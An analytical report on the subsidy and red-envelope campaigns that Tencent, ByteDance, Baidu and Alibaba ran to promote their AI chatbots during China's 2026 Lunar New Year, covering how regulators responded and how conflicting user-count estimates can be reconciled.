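Alibaba's coupons worked only for people who asked Qwen to buy something. Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu gave away cash, which is simpler and more attractive, but people can collect it without using the chatbot it is meant to promote. All three companies therefore tied some prizes to AI features. They differed mainly in how they brought people to the app. Tencent relied on users to invite each other, ByteDance used the country's biggest television show, and Baidu put its offer inside a search app that people already had.

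### Yuanbao's cash draw

From 1 February, anyone with an up-to-date version of Yuanbao could enter Tencent's cash draw. The top prize was a "Little Horse Card" worth 10,000 yuan, named for the coming Year of the Horse. A user drew the first one 44 seconds after midnight, according to Deep News' *Tencent Reveals Data on 1 Billion Yuan Cash Red Packet Campaign*, which relays Tencent's own report. On New Year's Eve, Tencent released 100 more cards, which users claimed within eight hours. If these were also worth 10,000 yuan each, the batch cost 1 million yuan, a thousandth of the 1 billion yuan budget.

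Most prizes were tiny. Users made more than 3.6 billion draws in 16 days, so even if Tencent paid out the full 1 billion yuan through these draws, the average draw was worth less than 0.28 yuan, or about four US cents.

Everyone could claim a basic red envelope without doing anything. Users earned extra draws by completing AI "tasks". Pekingnology's examples include asking Yuanbao to debunk a health rumour forwarded by an older relative, estimate the calories in a New Year feast, or organise a film night for people in different places. Users also got one more draw for each person who claimed an envelope through their link, up to a limit of 30, according to the Chinese media outlet 刺猬公社 (Ciwei Gongshe) in *微信封禁自家“兄弟”红包，打的什么牌？* (2026). At the average value, all 30 extra draws were worth a little over 8 yuan, so people presumably shared for the chance of winning 10,000 yuan.

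| Tencent's figure, 1–16 February | Amount |
|---|---|
| Draws on the main campaign page | Over 3.6 billion |
| AI tasks | Over 1 billion |
| Claims of envelopes that someone had shared | Over 210 million |
| People who received a shared envelope | Over 34 million |
| Envelopes unlocked with a greeting or puzzle | Over 64 million |
| Surprise envelopes in Yuanbao's group chats | Over 11 million |

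As a rough estimate, about 28% of the draws involved AI if each task earned one draw. Shared links account for at most about 6%, since each of the 210 million claims earned at most one draw. The other two-thirds would then have required neither a task nor a shared link. They were probably a daily allowance, because users claimed fastest at midnight, when the new day's envelopes appeared. The share that involved AI would be much higher if one task earned several draws.

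A "task" could also take very little work. Users completed the billion tasks in a section of the app called "Create", where one of the most popular templates, "Money Full Bag", produced a picture wishing people wealth. In Deep News' *Tencent Unveils New Spring Festival Red Envelope Feature in Yuanbao App*, Tencent said that image generation had risen 30-fold by 6 February and that the average user was spending over 80% more time in the app each day. It gave no starting level for either. Users received lottery tickets for making pictures, so these increases are weak evidence that they would make them without a reward.

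Yuanbao briefly crashed on 2 February, and Tencent attributed the crash to a sudden surge in traffic. On New Year's Eve a user in Xi'an asked the app for a greeting picture, requested several changes and got insults back, according to DoNews' *元宝*, a running list of news about the app. Tencent blamed a fault in the model and apologised.

Pekingnology gives 17 February as the end of the draw, while other accounts give 23 February. The earlier date fits better with Tencent's report, which came out on the 17th and reads like a final tally.

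### Yuanbao Pai

Tencent's main idea for keeping people coming back to Yuanbao was a group-chat feature called Yuanbao Pai, also known in English-language reports as Yuanbao Groups or Yuanbao Party. The chatbot takes part in the conversation. Anyone can type "@Yuanbao" to ask it a question, have it summarise what others have said or set a reminder, as Wu (2026) explains, and it can run check-ins for people who have promised each other to exercise or study. Members can also watch films or listen to music together, using technology from Tencent's video-conferencing service, according to Lu's *Tencent tests group-based AI social feature for Yuanbao assistant*. They invite friends by sending a link or a group number through WeChat or QQ, Tencent's older messaging app.

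Tencent started testing Yuanbao Pai with invited users on 26 January, which EyeShenzhen (2026) says was exactly 12 years after WeChat's red envelopes debuted. Tencent expected to open the feature to everyone after the holiday, but it had its own button in the app by 2 February. During the campaign, Tencent dropped surprise envelopes into the groups, and from 14 to 16 February it streamed basketball from the NBA's All-Star weekend there.

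In *Yuanbao Party Falls Short of Meeting Tencent's Great AI Expectations*, the commentator Ma Jinnan (2026) argued that none of this gave people a reason to leave WeChat. One person can switch to a cheaper food-delivery app, but a family has to move its group chat together. A red envelope might persuade each family member to install Yuanbao, but they would still go back to WeChat to talk. Ma Jinnan also doubted that friends want an AI in their conversations, comparing it to a passer-by who joins friends having a drink.

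The argument about moving is the stronger of the two. Many people would like a summary of 200 unread messages, but they need it in the group where the messages are. Tencent seems to have come to a similar view. DoNews reports that in May, WeChat began letting people forward a group's messages to Yuanbao for a summary without having to move.

### Why WeChat blocked Yuanbao's links

The offer of one draw per friend spread so widely that within two days, messages announcing that someone had sent a cash red envelope were filling family, work, alumni and neighbourhood groups on WeChat. Some groups removed members for spamming, according to Ma Jinnan, and users reportedly set up separate groups just for red-envelope links, where everyone needed other people to click.

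WeChat's standards for outside links have long forbidden this kind of "induced sharing", which means offering people a benefit for passing a link on. *WeChat responds to blocking Yuanbao* (2026), a post on the developer site Juejin, gives the rule as clause 2.1.2 and says that WeChat previously blocked links to other Tencent products, including its news service.

At first Tencent defended the draw, arguing in an internal letter that it differed from induced sharing because anyone could take the basic envelope with "no threshold". The Chinese news outlet The Paper reported the letter on 2 February, and Huang (2026) quotes it at length in *Sticking to the principle of "not disturbing users"*. The defence is weak because the senders, who were flooding the groups with links, earned a draw for each friend who claimed, even though recipients did not have to do anything in return.

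On the morning of 4 February, the first day users could withdraw their winnings, WeChat announced that it had restricted Yuanbao's links. It cited user complaints and said the campaign harassed users by using tasks and red envelopes to induce people to share links frequently in groups. Anyone who tapped a link now saw a warning and had to copy the address into a browser to open it. Yuanbao's team replied within about 15 minutes, promising to change the sharing system urgently.

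The same day, Yuanbao replaced the links with passwords, pieces of text that one user posts in a chat and another copies and takes to the Yuanbao app to claim the envelope. This got around WeChat's block, which stopped links from opening, because a password doesn't need to be opened in WeChat. But if users still earned a draw for every friend who claimed, they had the same reason to spam the groups as before.

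WeChat disrupted Tencent's own billion-yuan campaign, but it belongs to a different business group from Yuanbao and had more to lose. Huang argues that an exception for Yuanbao would have ruined WeChat's credibility when it enforced the rule against outsiders. The Juejin post adds that favouring a sister product could have invited an antitrust investigation. The post is only from a developer's blog, but its reasoning is plausible because WeChat was blocking rivals at the same time. DoNews reports that WeChat also blocked Baidu's red-envelope links on 4 February, and it restricted links to Qwen's offer, which opened two days later. WeChat had blocked Alipay's envelopes ten years earlier, but that block hurt only a competitor.

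Huang called the block a heavy blow to the campaign, but its effect on the app-store rankings is less clear. Yuanbao had been first among free iPhone apps in China for four days when WeChat imposed the block, and by 10 February it had dropped to sixth. Qwen's free tea giveaway had started in the meantime, which may also explain the drop, and Yuanbao was back in second place by 17 February. Tencent probably gained fewer new users because of the block, though the links had already been spreading for more than three days.

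### Doubao at the Spring Festival Gala

ByteDance had the Spring Festival Gala, so it did not need its users to pass anything on. According to official figures relayed by Pekingnology, an average of about 325 million people were watching at any given minute on 16 February, and the peak was more than 400 million. The Gala had 79% of the national television audience. *No Cross-talk for the First Time in 43 Years*, by Li, Yang and Yu, cites the state news agency Xinhua for a much larger figure of 23 billion "cumulative views". That is more than 16 views for every person in China, so it must include repeat views and probably short clips.

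The official partner was ByteDance's cloud-computing arm, Volcano Engine, but viewers mostly saw Doubao. Caixin's *ByteDance’s Doubao Dominates Spring Festival Gala With 1.9 Billion AI Interactions* (2026) describes repeated on-screen placements and references to the app during the show. Doubao's speech recognition helped translate song lyrics and supply background information during the broadcast. The hosts kept encouraging viewers to open the app and create a New Year greeting or a festive portrait of themselves for their profile picture.

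Viewers who opened Doubao could also enter draws for cash of up to 8,888 yuan (eight is a lucky number in China) and for more than 100,000 technology prizes. Many of the prizes also advertised Doubao. The robots, made by the Chinese company Unitree, spoke using Doubao's model, and the cars had Doubao-based assistants, according to Caixin Global. The cars included an Audi and a Mercedes-Benz, though the winner of the Mercedes-Benz apparently got only the right to use it. Someone who won a talking robot would keep using ByteDance's AI after the holiday. The draws gave viewers a reason to open the app, but few could win a technology prize, since there was only about one for every 3,250 people in the average audience of 325 million.

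ByteDance also released two new models shortly before the show. Doubao 2.0, its new language model, reached gold-medal level in mathematics and programming contests, according to 心月 (Xinyue, 2026), and ByteDance promoted it as better at long, practical tasks. These abilities probably mattered little to someone making a greeting card. Seedance 2.0, which generates video, suited television better. It had already gone viral abroad, and several Hollywood studios had sent ByteDance letters accusing it of copyright infringement. ByteDance said it was strengthening its safeguards.

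About a month earlier, when Seedance 2.0 was only about 30% of the way through its training, the Gala's directors had asked for help animating an ink painting of horses. Cheng's *ByteDance turns Lunar New Year gala into an AI bonanza* reports that engineers drew key frames, had the model fill in the motion between them and sometimes produced 100 or more versions a week. In the resulting minute of footage, the galloping horses kept their colours and shapes throughout. Other acts also used AI-generated scenery, and in at least one case the hosts revealed this only after the performance. The show both demonstrated and advertised the technology, and viewers could try a simple version on their phones straight away.

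### What 1.9 billion interactions means

ByteDance reported 1.9 billion AI interactions on New Year's Eve, including more than 50 million portraits and 100 million greetings. If each portrait or greeting counted as one interaction, together they made up about 8% of the total. ByteDance did not define "interaction" in its published figures, so the rest could be anything from questions about the performers to repeated attempts at a portrait. The total covers the whole day, not just the show.

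The portrait count is probably the most informative figure. If each person made one portrait, about 50 million people took part, or roughly one for every six or seven people in the average audience, which is a high response to a television invitation. The number of people would be lower if many made several, as people tend to do with pictures of themselves.

In the busiest minute, 9:46 p.m., Doubao's models processed 63.3 billion tokens. A host had just invited viewers to take part in another round. Tokens are the small units of text that AI models read and produce (Yang, 2026, *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*). A token is often a word or part of one.

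Pekingnology notes that this was slightly more than ten times the average rate at which OpenAI's API, its service for software developers, handles tokens. The comparison favors ByteDance because it sets one exceptional minute against an average and leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly. ByteDance's own figures are a better guide. In December, its models were processing about 50 trillion tokens a day, according to Cheng, or 35 billion a minute, so the Gala's peak was nearly twice the normal load at the time. Li Yutong (李宇彤, 2026) reports in *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro* that the daily figure had passed 180 trillion by June, or 125 billion a minute. Four months after the Gala, ByteDance's average rate was therefore about twice its peak that night, though these totals include businesses that use its models as well as people chatting with Doubao.

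Serving AI to a television audience still takes much more computing power than having viewers shake their phones, as WeChat did in 2015. A Volcano Engine executive told Cheng's publication that a red-envelope request needs less than one ten-thousandth of a TOPS (a unit of computing speed), while generating a picture or video can need about ten. The article puts the difference at millions of times, but those figures give a ratio of at least 100,000.

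Even so, the computing probably cost much less than the prizes. ByteDance charges developers up to 16 yuan per million tokens for short requests to its best Doubao 2.0 model. At that price, the peak minute would have cost about 1 million yuan, and four hours at that level of use about 243 million. Morgan Stanley valued the technology prizes at 1.5 billion yuan. The text almost certainly cost less than this estimate, because few minutes came close to the peak and ByteDance does not pay its own retail prices. Pictures and videos are priced separately and could have added a good deal.

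### Baidu's campaign inside search

Baidu's campaign was the smallest of those with an announced budget and attracted much less attention. From 26 January to 12 March, the company offered 500 million yuan to people who used Ernie inside its search app, with prizes of up to 10,000 yuan. Users could earn rewards for tasks such as searching with a photograph instead of words or having Ernie make a video.

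Baidu's budget averaged about 11 million yuan a day over 46 days, compared with roughly 60 million for Tencent's draw. Baidu also had far more people to divide it among. An equal share for each of the search app's roughly 700 million monthly users would have been 0.71 yuan for the whole campaign.

Baidu could be less generous because its users only had to press a different button in an app they already used. It also tried to reach new users through red-envelope links, which WeChat blocked on 4 February, but losing those links mattered less to Baidu than it would have to a company with no existing users.

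### Sharing, watching and searching

None of the 2026 cash campaigns left users with anything as lasting as the bank cards they linked to WeChat in 2014, so keeping those users would depend on whether they wanted to do the same things in March without a prize.

| | How people arrived | What they did for a prize | What they might keep doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | A message from a friend | Share envelopes, make pictures, ask questions | Bring Yuanbao into group chats |
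| ByteDance | An invitation on television | Make portraits and greetings | Use Doubao to create things |
| Baidu | The search app they already used | Search by photo, make videos | Ask Ernie instead of typing keywords |

Tencent's design looks the weakest on this test. It was best at teaching users to pass on red envelopes, which they had known how to do since 2014. Its AI tasks did better, since someone who finds that Yuanbao can debunk an uncle's health rumour may well ask it about the next one. But Tencent mixed those tasks with a lottery that people could enter without doing them, and its bigger idea, the group chat, depended on whole families moving to Yuanbao. In November, Tencent's president said the company had substantially cut its spending on Yuanbao after the app fell short of its hopes, according to TechNode's *Tencent cuts Yuanbao spending after AI app falls short of expectations*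 (2026).

Gala viewers at least had to use the AI to join in, and they got something to show their relatives, such as a New Year portrait. But these portraits are seasonal, and one evening is little time to learn anything. ByteDance had an easier job than Tencent because Doubao was already China's most popular chatbot. The show reminded many viewers of an app they already had, or gave them a first look at what it could do besides answer questions.

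Of these activities, photo search is the easiest to imagine people repeating, because they can use it to identify a plant or a pair of shoes on any day of the year. Baidu also gave its users more than six weeks to get used to it. But these people were already searching on Baidu, so the most it could hope for with many of them was to keep them from switching to Doubao.

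## How regulators responded to the subsidies

A week after Qwen's free tea offer began, China's market regulator called in the owners of all four chatbots, along with the main food-delivery companies, and warned them about their promotions. It announced no fines and did not mention AI, and the giveaways continued.

### The February meeting

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which enforces China's competition, pricing and consumer laws, met the companies on 13 February. It announced the meeting the next day, so some accounts date it to the 14th. *Market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions, cutthroat competition* (Cheng, 2026) lists seven companies: Alibaba, ByteDance's Douyin, Baidu, Tencent, JD.com, Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale, the Alibaba delivery service that handled Qwen's tea orders.

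The notice was only a few sentences long and did not mention chatbots or red envelopes. SAMR told the companies to obey the laws on unfair competition, prices, consumer rights and e-commerce, and to "further standardize" their promotions, according to the translation in Wallstreetcn's *The State Administration for Market Regulation interviewed platform companies such as Alibaba* (2026). It also reminded them to eliminate "involutionary" competition, a Chinese term for rivalry that exhausts those involved without improving anything.

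It is uncertain whether the AI giveaways prompted the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) to meet with companies in February 2026. The law firm CMS, in *China regulatory update*, lists the meeting under a heading about AI "red envelope" promotions but writes only that it "may have been related" to them. The list of companies SAMR called in is better evidence. SAMR had called in three delivery companies in May and July 2025, according to Caixin's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (2026), and it called in more companies in February 2026.

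| Company at the February meeting | Ran one of the four AI giveaways? | Called in over food delivery in 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes, through Qwen | Only through its delivery service, Ele.me |
| Taobao Flash Sale | Delivered Qwen's orders | Yes, under its old name, Ele.me |
| Douyin | Yes, its owner ran Doubao's | No |
| Baidu | Yes, through Ernie | No |
| Tencent | Yes, through Yuanbao | No |
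| JD.com | No | Yes |
| Meituan | No | Yes |

SAMR was most likely warning companies in the food-delivery contest and the AI contest at once. Every company on the list had taken part in at least one of the two. Baidu's inclusion is hard to explain without the AI contest, since it is a search company with no big delivery business. If SAMR had just invited the largest internet companies before a busy shopping week, it would probably have included Pinduoduo, one of China's biggest online retailers.

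If the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) meant its meeting as a warning, it had little visible effect. Alibaba extended Qwen's offer the same day SAMR announced the meeting, and ByteDance and Baidu went ahead with their campaigns as planned.

### Why officials worry about "involution"

China National Radio's *“价格战拼不出未来”* (2026), a report on a SAMR press conference, explains the official reasoning with an example of three sellers. The first charges nine yuan for a product, the second eight and the third 7.7. Once the price falls below cost, they can survive only by using cheaper materials, cutting corners or exaggerating in their advertising. Customers save a few yuan at first, but the industry ends up with worse products and no money for research or higher wages.

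Officials also worry about falling prices across the economy. Around the time of the giveaways, commentaries in official publications called for a "reasonable price recovery", according to the Asia Society. The commentaries warned of a spiral in which low prices reduce profits and incomes, people buy less, and companies cut prices again.

The food-delivery contest of 2025 had shown how expensive subsidy wars could become. The three main platforms spent an extra 156.8 billion yuan on marketing between April and December, according to the state broadcaster CCTV in *外卖平台，不得如此“补贴”！* (2026). Over the full year, the contest cut their profits by about 173 billion yuan, as much as the whole industry had earned in five years at its peak. The AI giveaways cost about 8 billion yuan, roughly a twentieth of the delivery platforms' extra marketing spending. But SAMR had spent much of the previous year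 trying to calm the food-delivery contest, so it had good reason to step in early when another subsidy war began.

### What the law forbids

Businesses in China may give things away, but the Price Law bars them from selling below cost to drive out rivals or monopolise a market, with exceptions for goods such as fresh food and surplus stock. Whether a discount is legal therefore depends on its purpose as well as its size.

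The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since 15 October 2025, bars platforms from forcing merchants, directly or indirectly, to sell below cost, as 钟 and 易 explain in *中国修改反不正当竞争法，2025年10月15日起施行*. Conduct counts as unfair competition only if it breaks a provision of the law, disrupts competition and harms other businesses or consumers, according to the text in Lifang Law's *2025年《反不正当竞争法》修订内容对照表* (2025). The law also caps the top prize in a promotional lottery at 50,000 yuan, which may be why the winner of ByteDance's Mercedes-Benz apparently got only the right to use it.

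On the day of the February meeting SAMR also published antitrust guidelines for online platforms, covering eight kinds of risk, as Caixin's *China Takes Aim at Online Platforms’ Monopolistic Practices* (2026) reports. The guidelines, *互联网平台反垄断合规指引*, are not binding, but they explain how SAMR reads the Anti-Monopoly Law, which is. Selling below cost breaks that law only if all of the following are true:

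- The company dominates a market. Regulators can consider its share of users or sales, its wealth, its hold over related markets and how easily customers can switch.
- It sells below cost, for example through excessive subsidies or by using profits from one business to support another.
- It has no good reason to do so.
- The low price excludes or restricts competition. Regulators look mainly at whether it pushes rivals out and whether the company could then profit unfairly from their absence.

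SAMR gives the example of a dominant platform that charges merchants nothing to join and subsidises them heavily for far longer than normal, then raises its fees sharply once its rivals have left.

Qwen would have been a poor target for such a case. Before the campaign it had fewer weekly users than Doubao, DeepSeek or Yuanbao, so it did not dominate the chatbot market. SAMR could have looked at Alibaba's position in online shopping instead, but Alibaba would still have had a good defence. Under the guidelines, promotions and new product launches are valid reasons for selling below cost if they last only a reasonable time. Qwen had been able to take food orders for less than a month, and most of the coupons lasted a few weeks. Alibaba could not have justified its giveaways by pointing to Tencent's and Baidu's, because matching a rival is generally not a valid reason under the guidelines.

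A dominant platform can also commit an abuse by blocking links without good reason. This is a potential problem for WeChat, which had just restricted links to Qwen's and Baidu's offers under its rule against induced sharing. Its best defence would be that it had treated Tencent's Yuanbao the same way, since the guidelines allow platform rules that are fair and do not discriminate.

### Later measures in 2026

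Regulators focused mostly on food delivery and online shopping for the rest of the year. None of the main measures specifically targeted subsidies for AI services.

National rules on platform pricing took effect on 10 April. They ban selling below cost to undercut rivals, and they ban forcing merchants to cut prices, according to the Chinese news site 环球网 (Huanqiu). The rules are binding and could in principle apply to a future giveaway, but they were not a response to the Lunar New Year giveaways, because the government issued them in December 2025.

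The largest penalty was for letting unlicensed food sellers operate, not for subsidies. SAMR fined seven platforms, including Taobao, Douyin, JD.com and Meituan, about 3.6 billion yuan, the Beijing News reports in *市场监管总局全链条治理内卷式竞争* (2026).

In June, Beijing's city regulator summoned five shopping platforms over misleading promotions. Taobao had advertised a "10 billion yuan subsidy" without confirming that it had put up that much of its own money, according to Global Times' *Major e-commerce platforms in China summoned by market regulator* (2026). It also refused to disclose how it had split the cost with merchants. Alibaba has likewise not published what Qwen's coupons cost or whether shops contributed.

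A week later SAMR published ten draft rules on food-delivery subsidies and invited comments until 17 July. Under the draft, platforms could not use large, long-running subsidies to restrict competition, or make shops join or help pay for a promotion, the state news agency Xinhua reports in *我国将规范外卖平台补贴行为 征求意见稿出台* (2026). Platforms would also have to publish information about each subsidy, including its amount and funding source, before and after it ran, according to CCTV.

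It is unclear whether the draft would cover a campaign like Qwen's. Qwen is a chatbot, but a food-delivery platform handled its tea orders. If the rules applied, Alibaba would have to say who paid for the tea.

SAMR was also working on tougher Price Law provisions against below-cost selling, and that revision was still under way in September. Its spokesperson, Shu Wei, promised to investigate the costs of companies that led malicious price-cutting, according to China National Radio.

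AI companies still offered steep discounts. During the Singles' Day shopping festival in November, Alibaba sold the first month of Qwen's office service for 0.01 yuan, and almost 100,000 people bought it within half an hour, according to *双11疯抢Token* (龚, 2026). The AI startups Zhipu and MiniMax halved the price of some subscriptions.

### The case against the giveaways

Most of the published criticism concerns subsidies for food delivery, so it is worth asking how much of it applies to chatbots.

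One complaint is that shops end up paying for promotions. In March, Beijing's regulator described a promotion in which the platform added as little as 1 yuan when the shop put in 6, and 2 yuan when the shop put in 8, CCTV reports. One restaurant's 28-yuan pork meal cost about 15.8 yuan to make. After a platform put it into a group promotion, the restaurant received only 9.9 yuan a meal and lost more than 5,000 yuan in ten days, according to 环球网.

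Zhang Jun, an economist at Fudan University, told CCTV that subsidy wars leave everyone worse off. A customer may get a milk tea for almost nothing, but the shop has to make up the loss by lowering its quality or service.

Beijing regulators found that Taobao Flash Sale had placed some merchants in promotions they could not leave, according to Jiemian News' *Beijing summons major platforms as scrutiny of "involution" intensifies*. One restaurant received as little as 2.58 yuan for a meal set originally priced at 19.8 yuan. These findings did not concern Qwen's coupons. Shops could have borne the cost of Qwen's tea in the same way, but Alibaba overspent its campaign budget, which suggests that it paid for much of the tea itself. The clearest harm to shops from Qwen's campaign was that they received more orders than they could handle.

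Another objection is that giveaways push prices down. Jones notes that similar contests in industries from food delivery to fast fashion have added to deflationary pressure in China. But a few weeks of free tea can't have affected prices much in so large an economy. The chatbots were also free already, so the giveaways didn't take revenue from a healthy subscription market.

The third objection is that subsidies favour whoever has the most money. SAMR concluded that delivery platforms had used their "capital advantages" to capture market share, and the analyst Liu Dingding said they had often squeezed smaller competitors (Yin, 2026, *New rules worked out to tighten scrutiny of food delivery platforms*).

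This objection fits chatbots better than the other two. Alibaba could pay for free tea out of its shopping profits, but a startup such as DeepSeek has no comparable business. A better model cannot easily compete with giveaways, at least for a few weeks. Still, DeepSeek had become China's second most popular chatbot without a shopping site or a messaging app behind it, so money was not the only way to win users.

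### The case for them

The giveaways also let people try ordering through a chatbot for free. Someone who has never done so cannot know whether it is useful, and a coupon compensates them for the trouble of finding out. SAMR recognises this argument in its guidelines, which allow temporary below-cost prices for new products.

The companies also wanted to reach older people and those in smaller cities, who have been slower to take up new technology, according to Caixin's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War to Win AI* (2026). It reports that 49% of the people who took part in Tencent's draw were in third-tier cities or smaller places. Well over half of China's population lives in such places, so they were still under-represented, even though many city workers had gone home for the holiday.

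Another argument is that competition for users improves the products. The Asia Society argues that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for people, improve when companies test them in real situations, and that China's huge shopping and payment apps are unusually good places to test them. Qwen's first week partly supports this. Alibaba learned how its service coped with far more orders than it had expected, which no laboratory test would have shown, but it could have learned much of this from a smaller campaign.

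龚, writing about the November discounts, thinks both sides are partly right, because low prices introduce more people to AI but also draw companies into another costly contest. 龚 also thinks many of the cheapest subscriptions go to bargain hunters who soon stop using them. The Asia Society similarly thinks the New Year campaigns will amount to "expensive traffic-buying" if users leave when the subsidies end.

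## How many users the giveaways brought

The best-known measure of the traffic the companies bought is Qwen's 203 million monthly users in February, from a ranking that the tracker AICPB published on 3 March. Qwen ranked third in the world, behind ChatGPT and Doubao, and had grown faster than any other app, by 552%. GMT8 Press (2026) reported the ranking in English but gave Qwen 2.03 billion users, more than China's population. The Chinese figure was presumably 2.03 *yi*, or 203 million, so this looks like the same kind of mistake that turned 8 billion yuan into 80 billion.

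Growth of 552% means that February's count was 6.52 times January's, so January's was about 31 million. That fits AICPB's earlier numbers. Qwen's predecessor, Tongyi, had 3.06 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025, according to DoNews' *月活从306万到1.58亿*. Particle's *Alibaba’s Qwen Tops Global AI App Growth in November* reports that AICPB's count for November was 18.34 million, up 149%, and Pandaily's *Global AI App Growth Ranking Released* (2025) gives the same growth rate. But in mid-January Alibaba announced that Qwen had more than 100 million monthly users, over three times AICPB's implied figure for that month.

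### Why Alibaba's count was higher

AICPB's counts cover less than Alibaba's do. In 2025, AICPB collected data from Apple's and Google's app stores and from Chinese Android stores but left out visits to chatbots' websites, according to Jiang's *Alibaba’s Quark surpasses ByteDance’s Doubao, DeepSeek as China’s top AI app*.

Alibaba did not define its figure of 100 million users. Internet Info Agency (2026) said the number covered the consumer side of Qwen, and noted that people could also use Qwen on the web and on computers. Alibaba's previous milestone, 30 million in December, combined the phone app, website and computer version, according to AWISEE's *Qwen App*, so the 100 million probably did too. Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026) is clearer about February, reporting more than 300 million monthly users of consumer-facing Qwen "across all platforms".

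Visits to Qwen's website can explain only part of the gap. ToolsWithAI's *China AI Products Web Traffic TOP 20* (2026) puts them at 34.9 million in January and 31.6 million in February. Even if every visit came from a different person who did not have the app, adding them to AICPB's counts would give only 66 million users for January and 235 million for February. People using the computer version may account for some of the rest. Alibaba may also count people who reach Qwen through its other services, or AICPB's estimates may be too low. Another tracker, Xsignal, had already put Qwen at 40 million monthly users in December, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba's Qwen app hits 40 million users* (2025).

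| Source of the Qwen count | Before the giveaway | February | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AICPB | About 31 million a month (implied) | 203 million a month | Phone app |
| Alibaba | Over 100 million a month | Over 300 million a month | All platforms (probably also in January) |
| QuestMobile | 17 million a week | 134, 165 and 127 million a week | App; exact scope not stated |

QuestMobile's three weekly figures, which Wallstreetcn took from Morgan Stanley's research, run from 2 to 22 February.

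These sources' estimates of Qwen's growth range from threefold to nearly tenfold, but their estimates of how many users it gained are much closer. AICPB's monthly count rose by about 170 million and Alibaba's by 200 million. In QuestMobile's data, the best week was 148 million above the earlier average. Qwen therefore probably had between 150 and 200 million more users in February than before the giveaway.

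Two other sources point to a smaller rise. AppInChina's *China LLM Index* (2026), updated in March, gives Qwen 87.4 million monthly users, behind Doubao, Yuanbao and DeepSeek, but does not specify the month. If the figure is for February, it is very hard to reconcile with QuestMobile's, since a month's user count cannot be lower than the count for any week in that month. Alibaba also says that about 140 million people had made their first AI purchase through Qwen by the end of February.

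The other is DianDian's *The AI search index has reached a new high* (2026), which covers only Apple's App Store. It found that Qwen's downloads rose by 36% from January to February and its "user activity" by 59%, far less than AICPB's 552%. If a quarter of Qwen's January users had iPhones, the number on other phones would have had to grow about eightfold for AICPB's total to be right. Android users may well have responded more to free tea, but a difference that large seems unlikely, especially as Qwen led Apple's chart for eight days. DianDian does not define "user activity", so the figure may not be a count of people.

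### The busiest days

For daily users there are two main sets of estimates. Morgan Stanley used QuestMobile's, while Pan and Goh reported AICPB's on 25 February.

| App | QuestMobile, before | QuestMobile, peak | AICPB, early February | AICPB, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 84 million (10 February) | 144.5 million (16 February) | About 25 million (implied) | Over 100 million (16 February) |
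| Qwen | 7 or 17 million | 73.5 million (7 February) | Under 10 million | 30 million (16 February) |
| Yuanbao | 7 million (January) | 40.5 million (16 February) | 20 million | 50 million (16 February) |
| Ernie's separate app | 627,000 (average for the year to date) | 826,000 | Not in the survey | Not in the survey |

The estimates differ most for Qwen. QuestMobile's peak is more than twice AICPB's and came nine days earlier, on the second day of the free tea giveaway. Alibaba had not published a daily count that could resolve the difference, according to Michigan Public (2026).

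Alibaba's order numbers make QuestMobile's estimate look more likely. QuestMobile estimated that 58.5 million people used Qwen on 6 February and that about 14.8 million of them took part in the promotion. Alibaba reported 15 million orders that day. Over the next five days, orders averaged about 21 million a day. If Qwen never had more than 30 million daily users and each customer ordered once a day, around 70% of users would have had to order on an average day. The share would be lower if some people ordered several times a day, but that many orders from 30 million users still seems unlikely when the app was overloaded and turning customers away.

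According to QuestMobile, only 27% of Qwen's users on 7 February, or 19.7 million, took part in the promotion. Far fewer than the remaining 54 million had been using the app a few days earlier, so many of those who did not take part were new or returning users. Some probably came for the tea but got an error message. Others may have installed the app so that a friend could get a coupon, or seen one of Alibaba's many advertisements. Wallstreetcn does not say what someone had to do to count as a participant.

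The two peak figures for Doubao may be compatible, since QuestMobile's 144.5 million is "over 100 million", but the starting figures conflict. Pan and Goh report that Doubao's peak was about four times its level in early February, which implies roughly 25 million daily users before the Spring Festival Gala. QuestMobile's figure for 10 February is 84 million.

The lower figure of 25 million daily users is hard to believe. AICPB itself put Doubao at 168 million monthly users in November, so the average user would have opened the app on only four or five days a month. KrASIA had also reported 100 million daily users in December. If QuestMobile is right, Doubao's daily use rose by 60 million people, or 72%, in the six days to the Gala, which is far less than a quadrupling. Doubao reached 253 million users over the week that began with the Gala, compared with an average of 179 million for the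 year so far.

AICPB's peak for Yuanbao is close to Tencent's own claim. Tencent announced on 18 February that the app had passed 50 million daily users and reached 114 million monthly users, according to Pekingnology. The match is only weak support for AICPB's figure, because AICPB published a week later and could have drawn on the announcement. QuestMobile's highest weekly figure for Yuanbao was 56 million users. If Tencent's daily figure and QuestMobile's weekly figure counted the same thing, nearly everyone who used Yuanbao that week would have opened it on a single day. Tencent may be including people who use Yuanbao inside WeChat.

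### Did Qwen start from 7 million or 17 million?

Wallstreetcn reports that Qwen had 17 million daily users before the giveaway, but it also gives 17 million as the average number of weekly users since the start of the year. Both figures could be right only if nearly everyone who used Qwen in a given week opened it every day, which would be extraordinary for any app.

The 17 million is almost certainly the weekly average. Pekingnology, citing Reuters, reports that Qwen's daily users jumped from 7 million to 58 million on 6 February. DoNews puts the one-day rise at 51 million, which gives the same starting point. Xsignal's December estimate of 19 million weekly users, which KrASIA reported, is also close to 17 million. (The average must leave out the weeks of the giveaway, when Qwen had well over 100 million weekly users.)

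The mistake leads Wallstreetcn to understate Qwen's gain in daily users. It subtracts 17 million from the peak and gets 56.5 million. With the correct starting figure of 7 million, the gain is about 66 million, slightly more than Doubao's. That means Qwen's daily users grew more than tenfold in the first two days of the campaign, rather than a little over fourfold.

### How trackers estimate app use

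Only the company that runs an app can count everyone who opens it. Outside firms have to estimate, and there are two common ways to do this.

One way to estimate an app's users is to monitor a sample of phones and scale up. If a firm monitors 1 million phones to represent 1 billion people, each phone stands for 1,000 people, so 73,500 phones opening Qwen on Saturday would mean an estimated 73.5 million users. But if half of those users live in counties and villages, and the firm monitors only half as many phones there as it should, it will miss about 18 million of them unless it gives the rural phones extra weight. This could easily affect Qwen, since nearly half of its holiday orders came from counties and rural areas.

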